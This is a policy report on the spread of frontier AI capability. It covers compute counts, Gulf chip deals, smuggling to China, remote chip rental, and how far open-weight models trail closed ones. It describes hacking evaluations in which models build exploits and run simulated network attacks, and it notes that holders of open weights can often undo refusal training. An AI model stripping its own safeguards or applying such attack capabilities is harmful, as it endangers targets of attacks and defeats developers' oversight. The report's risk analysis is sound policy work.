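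A count by compute can badly understate a developer's capability. None of DeepSeek's models is among the 33, yet Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1 appeared. Such a count can also overstate capability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model.

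Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he cannot see their figures, IT之家 reports. Other developers may therefore have more models above 10^26 than Anthropic does. Anthropic's spending also shows that compute still matters, since the money goes to experiments, serving customers and many smaller training runs as well as the largest. A developer's total compute now separates leaders from followers better than the size of any single run does.

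### The developers behind them

Test scores can also be used to compare developers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated how much earlier American models had reached K3's level. The estimate was 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding tasks. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's capabilities index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test.

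Moonshot would count as a frontier developer on one index and a trailing one on the other. The longer gap is the more convincing estimate for dangerous capabilities. Moonshot's 35 published tests included none on hacking, biology or chemistry, and K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on hard mathematics problems. In October 2026 Epoch found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking tests, performed as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. American companies may also hold back their strongest models, which would make the true gap longer.

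These developers also earn less than the leaders. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The table's nine trailing developers outside China are those that Epoch's 2025 list places above 10^25 FLOP, excluding the five leaders and Inflection. Aramco's place is uncertain because Epoch's estimate for it is only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

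Nine is probably an undercount. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. This is only a rough guide to how many firms expect to build such models, because a firm can train one without publishing a plan.

Many more countries qualify at a lower compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists 45 large-scale models from the European Union and 41 from the United Kingdom as of 2025, while the United States had over half of the world total and China a quarter. These models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars or more. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) explains that such counts use the location of the developers' institutions, so a model with authors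 in two countries counts once for each. The British total can therefore include models from Google DeepMind, an American-owned laboratory in London.

### National model projects

Several governments are supporting domestic models, mostly on American chips. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 and rented Nvidia chips for some of them. In January 2026 it dropped two, including the internet company Naver, whose model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The government wanted models trained from scratch in Korea, so it had to decide how much a team could borrow before it counted as adapting a model rather than training one.

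India's government gave the startup Sarvam AI use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months in 2025. At a third of peak speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in that time, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4. Projects use much of their compute on experiments and failed runs, so training the models will have taken less. Sarvam presented two models in February 2026, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

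France relies on a private company, Mistral, in which the state investment bank Bpifrance holds a stake. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The United Arab Emirates has both trained its own models and adapted an existing one. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. In 2025, an Emirati university and the company G42 released K2 Think, which was adapted from one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

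Gulf governments may soon have far more compute than these projects used. Egan reports that a May 2025 agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 120 times the number used to train Falcon 180B. Access to chips alone has not yet produced a frontier developer outside the United States, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* still places the United States and China far ahead of other countries. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026, attributes to those two countries nearly all of the estimated compute used to train the notable models in Epoch's database.

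### Where the chips are

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) mapped AI data centers using the customer websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe. It found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centers, and 132 of them had AI chips. The 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. More than 150 countries had none of these regions.

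The figure of 24 is an upper limit on the countries where these nine companies rent out training chips. It is a poor guide to who could train a large model, because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000. The study also leaves out chips that companies such as Meta keep for their own use, as well as national supercomputers and smaller cloud firms. The researchers propose three measures, of which the territory that holds a data center is only one. The others are the nationality of its owner and that of the chip supplier. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, adds that a government with legal authority over a site may still be unable to restrict its use, depending on the government's power to enforce its rules and on the company's cooperation.

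The chips are much more concentrated when measured by performance. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) points out that the data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Secret or unreported clusters could therefore change the shares. The location of the chips also does not identify their users, since customers in other countries can rent them.

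Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about a quarter, or roughly five million H100 equivalents, which implies a world total of about 20 million. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be between 8 and 9 percent of that.

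### The uncounted adapters

No public register lists the people and organizations that modify AI models, and the main databases leave them out on purpose. Epoch, for example, counts all versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as one model and treats DeepSeek's R1 as part of V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. Kumar and Manning warn that European rules could also apply to companies that modify large models, which would cover more firms than their forecast suggests.

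Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its open Qwen series. Many of these are trivial variations, and one person can publish dozens, so the number of developers is much smaller, though very likely at least in the thousands.

The models available to them are also getting stronger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year. The largest open models need more hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes and need 35 H100s to hold them, or 18 if compressed to half a byte. A university, a mid-sized company or a small country's government can rent that many chips from abroad, so the absence of AI data centers in 150 countries does little to limit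 how many actors can adapt these models.

Thousands of actors can fine-tune a model, but probably far fewer can make one much more capable through large-scale reinforcement learning. No published estimate separates the two groups.

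## Do exported chips and data centers create new developers of dangerous AI?

Up to December 2026, exported chips have done more to strengthen existing developers, mostly in China, than to create new ones. The Gulf states are the most likely exception. They have money and energy to spare and are now buying chips in numbers that only the largest American companies could afford a few years ago.

Chips outside the United States can increase an actor's AI capabilities in several ways. The host country can buy them and train its own models. It can also seize or pressure a foreign-run data center. A thief can copy the weights of a model running there. The buyer can pass the chips to a user or country the exporter did not approve (diversion). A rival developer can rent the chips over the internet without importing them (remote access).

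### The Gulf projects

In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips. G42 will build it and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a page on the Emirati president's website. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

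G42 is hard to separate from the state. It is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States.

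According to the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the deal lets the UAE import 500,000 top chips a year, of which G42 would keep a fifth for its own cloud and American companies would take the rest. Just Security pointed out that nobody had made clear what role G42 would play in managing the chips it did not own.

The first approvals were much smaller. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received licenses in September 2025 to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this modest beside the roughly 500,000 chips in a gigawatt of data center capacity. By that ratio, 35,000 chips would take up about 70 megawatts.

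The United States loosened the limits in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the UAE's government agencies, including its defense ministry and armed forces, import advanced chips without a license. The rule gives the same right to eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and, until April 6, 2027, to G42 and its subsidiary Core42. After that date, G42 and Core42 must apply for approval unless they have become American companies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this condition. The law firm expects the rule to serve as the template for other partner countries. For now, no other state in the Middle East, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced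 technology* (2026).

Very little of this capacity was running by late 2026. Epoch AI projected that the first two buildings of Stargate UAE, with 200 megawatts of capacity, would open in December. Epoch's November listing still showed no operating capacity, although the latest satellite image it used was a year old. The war that began in February 2026 has changed plans for the rest of the campus. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Emirati officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites, some underground, according to The Straits Times. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

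Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and it is working with Elon Musk's xAI on a 500-megawatt data center, according to Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026). In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller and firmer plan for about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts, starting that quarter. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts will serve an unnamed American customer. The first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom is also foreign, the cloud company Nebius, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

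### What the local share could train

A GB300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. If chips run at a third of their peak speed, this ratio can be used to estimate how long each block of Gulf chips would take to perform 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed.

| Chips | H100 equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's 84-megawatt plan, minus the American customer's part | about 27,000 | just over 4 months |
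| The 35,000 chips licensed to G42 or to Humain in 2025 | about 87,500 | 40 days |
| G42's reported share of one year's quota | about 250,000 | 2 weeks |
| Stargate UAE at full size, projected for 2028 | about 2 million | under 2 days |

These times assume the owner uses every chip for one training run and succeeds on the first attempt. G42's 35,000 licensed chips provide about a twentieth of the total compute OpenAI uses. Even so, a company that already knew how to train a strong model could train one with the chips in any of these rows.

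When the Gulf chip deals were announced, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed thresholds for judging them in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*. If the main aim is to keep frontier development in the United States, they considered the risk manageable at tens of thousands of chips over two or three years. More than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on course for frontier-scale data centers. If one company received a million or more by 2027, that could be enough to build the world's largest training cluster.

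By this standard the 2025 licenses were manageable, but two years of G42's reported share would exceed the 400,000 threshold. Humain's hoped-for 600,000 chips, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, would exceed the million threshold if they arrived quickly enough. The thresholds were also set when most observers thought frontier models needed more compute than Anthropic's turned out to need. The safe number of chips may therefore be lower than the two analysts thought, at least for a buyer with good methods.

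So far the hosts have produced modest models. The UAE's Falcon models and K2 Think trail the leading systems, and Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) describes Humain's Arabic-language model, Allam, as the start of a range that now includes chat and office products. Nothing published about these models suggests that they have dangerous capabilities not already available elsewhere.

The chips would also let the hosts run many copies of an existing model, and much sooner. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about ten can hold Moonshot's Kimi K3. With some memory set aside for the model's work, 35,000 chips could run nearly 3,000 copies at once, each answering many requests. A state could therefore automate hacking or surveillance on a large scale without training its own model, and could fine-tune Kimi K3 for the purpose. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that tens of thousands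 of chips are enough for nuclear weapons modeling and advanced intelligence analysis, but they doubt that limits at this level would work, because a government can rent as much computing power from the cloud.

Mostly the same chips can run models and train them, but a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, while separate copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings. Spreading the Emirati campus over several sites would therefore make it less convenient for one huge training run, though still usable. Scattered chips can also help with reinforcement learning by running the practice tasks and collecting the model's answers. An exporter that licenses chips for serving customers therefore cannot assume that they will never help to train a model.

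A buyer of exported chips can also become a supplier, bringing compute to developers in a country that was not part of the original sale. G42, for example, has agreed to install a supercomputer in India that uses chips from the American company Cerebras, according to Ghosh (2026), *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*.

### Seizure and theft

If the Emirati government seized Stargate UAE after its completion, it would gain far more compute than G42's own share. The site would hold two million H100 equivalents, more than all of OpenAI's data centers held in 2026. With the staff to use it, the government would have as much training capacity as a leading American developer.

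Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think that nationalizing several companies' data centers and combining them would not be straightforward, which is one reason they prefer dividing chips among many owners. They also point out that AI chips last only three to five years. A government that seized a site could not expect replacements, and it would lose the engineers and software updates that keep the machines running.

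The threat of losing future chips deters a host government from seizing the ones on its territory only if it wants the next generation more than immediate control of the present one. If AI progress is gradual, almost any host would prefer to keep buying. But if a host came to believe, as Aschenbrenner does, that two years of advanced AI could decide its security, losing replacement chips in year four would deter it much less. The case for treating seizure as a serious danger depends on that forecast, and no host government has yet acted on it.

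A host government is more likely to pressure a data center's operator than to seize the site. It controls the site's electricity, its permits and its staff's visas, and it could ask the operator for priority use of the chips or for information about customers. In the UAE, the armed forces have less reason to apply such pressure than before because they can now import chips themselves.

A thief who copied a model's weights could run and fine-tune that model but could not train the next one. Weights can be stolen even from sites that only run models, because the operator has to load them onto the machines there. A small data center serving local customers could expose a model that took 100,000 chips to train.

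Public evidence about this risk is thin. The precedent usually cited is the Saudi agents inside Twitter, who took user data, not a model. Just Security suggested that companies might resist putting everything on a single campus because doing so would make commercial espionage easier. In *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company statement carried by AAP, G42 says it will govern its chips under a compliance program called the Regulated Technology Environment. Such a program may stop an outsider, but it is harder to judge whether it would stop the host country's intelligence service, whose head may have authority over the company.

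### Chips that reach China without a license

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is more than five times the number of chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Cases since then suggest that large quantities of chips have been smuggled. In 2026 American prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of working with a Southeast Asian company and a series of brokers to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified the company as a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI effort. According to Bloomberg's sources, American officials suspect that the firm helped smuggle billions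 of dollars' worth of servers and that Alibaba was one of the final customers.

Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first phase of Stargate UAE works out to about $30,000 per H100 equivalent, including buildings. At that price, servers worth $2 billion would contain roughly 67,000 H100 equivalents, close to the number the United States licensed to Humain. The courts have not yet tested the allegations, and smugglers may charge more than the normal price.

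Checks on buyers have been weak. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore had opened a fraud investigation into shipments of Nvidia servers after an anonymous tip. It also reported that Nvidia had earlier asked Super Micro and Dell to confirm that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they bought, which suggests that Nvidia couldn't be sure where the chips were.

The main beneficiaries of diversion seem to be Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, that could already train strong models. Diversion therefore raises the level that existing developers can reach but creates few new ones. Smuggled chips are still more troubling than rented ones in one respect, because the owner can use them in secret, including for military work, and no cloud company can switch them off.

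### Chinese laboratories in other countries' data centers

For most of 2025 and 2026, Chinese developers could rent advanced chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. American rules required licenses to export advanced chips to China or to companies with Chinese parents anywhere in the world, and the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the second requirement in guidance of May 2026. But a Singaporean company could still buy chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

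The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, based on visits to sites in four countries and interviews with more than 30 people, found that Megaspeed had sent chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Such remote service is not necessarily illegal, but it can be if the provider acts on behalf of a Chinese company.

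American officials were also examining whether Megaspeed had sent some of its chips on to China. Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it inspected the company's data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The gap is suspicious but doesn't prove smuggling, because the missing chips could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, Thairath Online reported.

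Events in November 2026 give a better idea of how much rented chips mattered, after a new American rule (described in a later section) restricted Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, that November. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the same reporting, says the restrictions could delay it into 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap behind competitors at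 up to nine months.

These are forecasts by companies and their insiders, who may have reasons to exaggerate the damage. American developers were also cracking down on distillation in the same weeks, so losing chips cannot be the only cause of the delay. But if losing rented chips would double the time Moonshot needs for its next model, compute exported to third countries was helping it considerably to stay close to the frontier.

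Remote access also helps newcomers, such as the Emirati institute behind Falcon 180B, because renting chips is cheaper and quicker than building a data center. Unlike an export, a rental lets the cloud company close the account, provided it knows who the customer is and what they are doing.

### Licensed sales to China since January 2026

The United States has also begun to consider allowing direct sales of some of these chips to China. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. A January 2026 rule replaced the near-automatic refusal of licenses for these exports with case-by-case review, as JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. The rule covers the H200, comparable chips such as AMD's MI325X, and weaker ones. Exporters must show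 that the chips are available in the United States, that the sale will not reduce American supply, and that the buyer has adequate security, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* (2026).

The H200 calculates no faster than the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which helps most with running large models. It also works well for training, and Mistral used it to train Large 3, so even one medium-sized license could supply enough chips for a serious training run.

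Supporters hoped that these sales would take customers from Huawei. On the day the rule came out, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a statement by David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the H200. If Beijing turns the chips away to protect its own chipmakers, American sales can't slow Huawei much. If Beijing later accepts them, the chips will go to developers who already have the people and methods to use them, bringing those developers closer to the frontier.

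### Would refused buyers turn to Huawei?

Chinese chips could replace the ones the United States withholds only if China made more than it needs at home, was willing to export them, and found foreign buyers who would accept them in place of Nvidia's.

The evidence on Huawei's output counts against the substitution argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had about four-fifths of an H100's peak speed, so that year's output would have equaled at most 160,000 H100s, less than the first phase of Stargate UAE alone. Press reports later in 2025 put Huawei's 2026 target at about 600,000 of these chips. Meeting that target would produce the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s,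 well under half of the UAE's reported yearly quota from Nvidia.

Exports have been smaller still. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the announcement a day later. The behavior of Chinese developers is stronger evidence of a shortage, because it is more recent and they have strong political reasons to choose Huawei. In late 2026 they were still renting Nvidia chips abroad and expected long delays if they had to stop. China is unlikely to send hundreds of thousands of chips to the Gulf while its own best laboratories are short of them.

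Gulf governments had a choice of suppliers and accepted American conditions, including reducing their ties with China, to get Nvidia's chips. This supports part of the adoption-first case, since the sale drew the UAE, a wealthy state, away from Chinese technology. It also suggests that without the sale the UAE would have had much less compute, because Huawei probably would not have supplied an equal amount.

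The substitution argument is stronger over a longer period and for weaker chips. Tom's Hardware argues that strict controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster, and by some counts Huawei planned to about double its output in 2026. Running a model is also easier than training one, so Chinese chips are likely to become good enough for running models first. A buyer refused American chips could also rent from the Chinese cloud companies that already operate AI data centers in other countries. By the end of the decade, American restraint might therefore do little to limit how many governments can run and adapt strong models, though in 2026 it could still limit how many had enough compute to train one.

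### How much the shortage of chips has held newcomers back

In 2025, 24 countries had cloud regions with chips suited to training, but only four had a developer that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 export licenses for G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia each cover about 29 times the compute Mistral used to train Large 3. If developers lacked only compute and not skilled people, the UAE and Saudi Arabia should soon be producing stronger models than Mistral does.

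Chinese developers, by contrast, have large teams and good methods but say they lack compute. A developer in Beijing or Hangzhou is therefore likely to reach a dangerous capability with an extra 50,000 chips sooner than one in Riyadh would, even if the chips were sold to Riyadh and the Chinese developer only rents them.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also note that many of the countries buying chips are short of AI talent and that the United States and China are likely to remain the world's AI centers. But they think the Gulf's energy and capital could make its states serious competitors if they receive chips at the planned scale. Wealthy states can hire some of the talent they lack, since researchers move for high salaries and plentiful compute, as several have done between American companies.

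The talent shortage may also matter less in a few years if AI systems do more of the research. The chips that the United States licenses to the Gulf in 2026 will still be running then, and the UAE's failure to keep up after Falcon would be weak evidence of what the chips' owners could do with them.

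## Do open models and distillation put dangerous capabilities in more hands?

Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities faster than any sale of chips. A government that buys 35,000 chips still needs engineers and data to train a strong model, while anyone with the right hardware can run published weights. In late 2026 the best open models can do roughly what the best closed models on the market could do three to ten months earlier, depending on how researchers measure the gap. Distillation spreads capabilities less directly. It mainly helps companies that can already train strong models, but several of them then publish their own weights.

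### Why nobody can take a release back

Open model weights are harder to control than exported chips. A chip exporter can count the chips, refuse the next shipment and wait for the old ones to wear out. But anyone with a gigabit connection can download Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights in a little over six hours. The copy works as well as the original, and the developer has no way to find it or switch it off.

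Licenses add little control. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's license for K3 lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and that its extra conditions apply mainly to large businesses that sell access to it or build products on it. A group planning an attack would ignore a license anyway.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, weighs the benefits of open models against the developer's loss of control. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it not changing, and some safety research needs access to the weights. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor for abuse, close accounts, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Users who have the weights can also often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

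Losing control over a released model matters most when its developer has overlooked a dangerous capability. A company that discovers three months after launch that its model can plan a serious attack can start blocking those requests the same day if the model is closed, but can only warn people if it has published the weights.

Many users of open models rent access from hosting companies instead of downloading the models. These companies can monitor customers much as a closed developer does. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one American host, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026. But if one host turns a customer away, the customer can go to another, or rent chips and run a private copy.

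### How researchers measure the lag

Most published figures for how far open models lag behind closed ones use the same method. A researcher takes an open model's test score, finds the first closed model that scored as high, and counts the time between the two releases. For example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Researchers differ mainly in the tests they use.

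Epoch AI combines many tests into its capabilities index and averages the lag over time. Between January and May 2026, the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka uses a similar all-round index from Artificial Analysis.

An independent 2026 analysis treated 17 benchmarks separately. For most of them, it set a marker at every five percentage points and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass it, which gave about 110 measurements. It separated the nine benchmarks with public questions from the eight whose questions are at least partly secret.

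The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which it chose because developers could not have trained on them. AISI measured only hacking. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also tested models in simulated company networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests.

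| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, with two private tests | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
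| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Private tests show longer lags than public ones, probably because developers train their models on published questions or very similar tasks. CAISI's result is consistent with this. Hosting problems could also explain part of the difference, since testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a poorly configured host would lower the scores.

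A model can come close to the frontier in everyday coding and still be far behind in a dangerous capability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared K3 with the American models that were best at hacking. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that took full control of the target, and K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

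That gap did not last long. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Z.ai's new open model could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done when it was announced five months earlier. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's figure for the same model is only slightly longer than five months.

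### Whether the gap is closing

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3 because no better open model had appeared. A lag measured in the week of a major open release will therefore look short.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, the open model Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The independent analysis found instead that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown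 since.

Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point. Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in April 2026, but Anthropic had already released two better versions of Opus. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that developers can train toward popular tests. K3 beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. AISI did find that open models' lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, but it noted that the newer result came before developers of open models had tried to match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

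All these figures give the age of the closed model that today's best open model equals. But a government deciding how to prepare needs to know when open models will equal today's best closed model. In July 2026 scaling01, who had put K3 about five months behind by the usual method, also estimated this wait and found it longer. If their trends continued, Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview's general level about 8.6 and 8.8 months after its release, respectively.

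Unreleased models make the true lag longer still. Developers test a finished model for weeks or months before selling it, and they may keep the strongest ones to themselves. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released the closely related Fable 5. On December 3, the best American open model had the same score as Fable 5 on Raschka's index, which put it 177 days behind. Counting from mid-February would make the lag 291 days. Open developers also hold their models back, so the true figure is probably between 177 and 291 days. Only the developer and those it gives early access can use the extra months to prepare.

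### Will costly models pull away from cheap ones?

If the leading companies keep spending more, their models might eventually move out of everyone else's reach. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined this question in July in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* and found that the answer depends on the measure used.

They compare a leader whose spending on compute grows every year with a follower whose spending stays the same. Both benefit from better methods and cheaper chips. The leader's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor, a. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure of performance, P, "meek" if the gap between the two eventually disappears:

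lim (t → ∞) [P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)] = 0

Here C₀ is the compute both start with and t is the number of years. Any measure with an upper limit is "meek". For example, nobody can score above 100 percent on a test, so the leader gets close to the top and the follower gets there later. A measure without a limit is usually "mighty", meaning the gap never closes. The exceptions grow extremely slowly, more slowly than log(log C).

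The same difference in ability can look small or large depending on the measure. Suppose a model fails at each step of a task with probability ε. The longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A follower with a 1 percent error rate can manage about 69 steps, and a leader with a 0.1 percent error rate about 690. The error rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the leader can handle tasks ten times as long. In chess, the measure that matters to most people has a limit: whether an engine can beat the best humans. Stronger engines keep beating weaker ones, but a cheap phone can already defeat the world champion.

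Fogelson and colleagues think some dangerous capabilities have a threshold past which further improvement adds little to the harm, such as reliably guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon. Others have no obvious limit, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit at once, or depend on staying ahead of defenders who are also improving.

A developer reaches a capability that requires a fixed amount of effective compute, C*, after log(C*/C₀) / log *g* years, where C₀ is its starting effective compute and *g* is its annual growth factor. If the leader and follower start from the same C₀ and have growth factors *b* and *a*, the follower takes log *b* / log *a* times as long. Suppose better methods and cheaper chips multiply everyone's effective compute by 8.5 a year, in line with the middle estimates in an earlier section, and the leader also doubles its spending every year.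 The follower then takes about 1.3 times as long, so it reaches a capability that took the leader three years about one year later, and one that took six years about two years later.

Under these assumptions the delay grows, but the follower always reaches the same capabilities eventually. Fogelson and colleagues similarly expect chip controls to delay access to such capabilities without preventing it. Their result describes the long run, and a leader can extend the delay by keeping its best methods secret. An open release by any developer between the two ends the follower's wait immediately.

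### Who makes the leading open models

Chinese companies make the strongest open models of late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score among them on Raschka's index, with 337 points, while Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, has 368. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest of them at hacking. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is weaker but very cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with the Claude models in its comparison, though V4 Pro didn't get as far.

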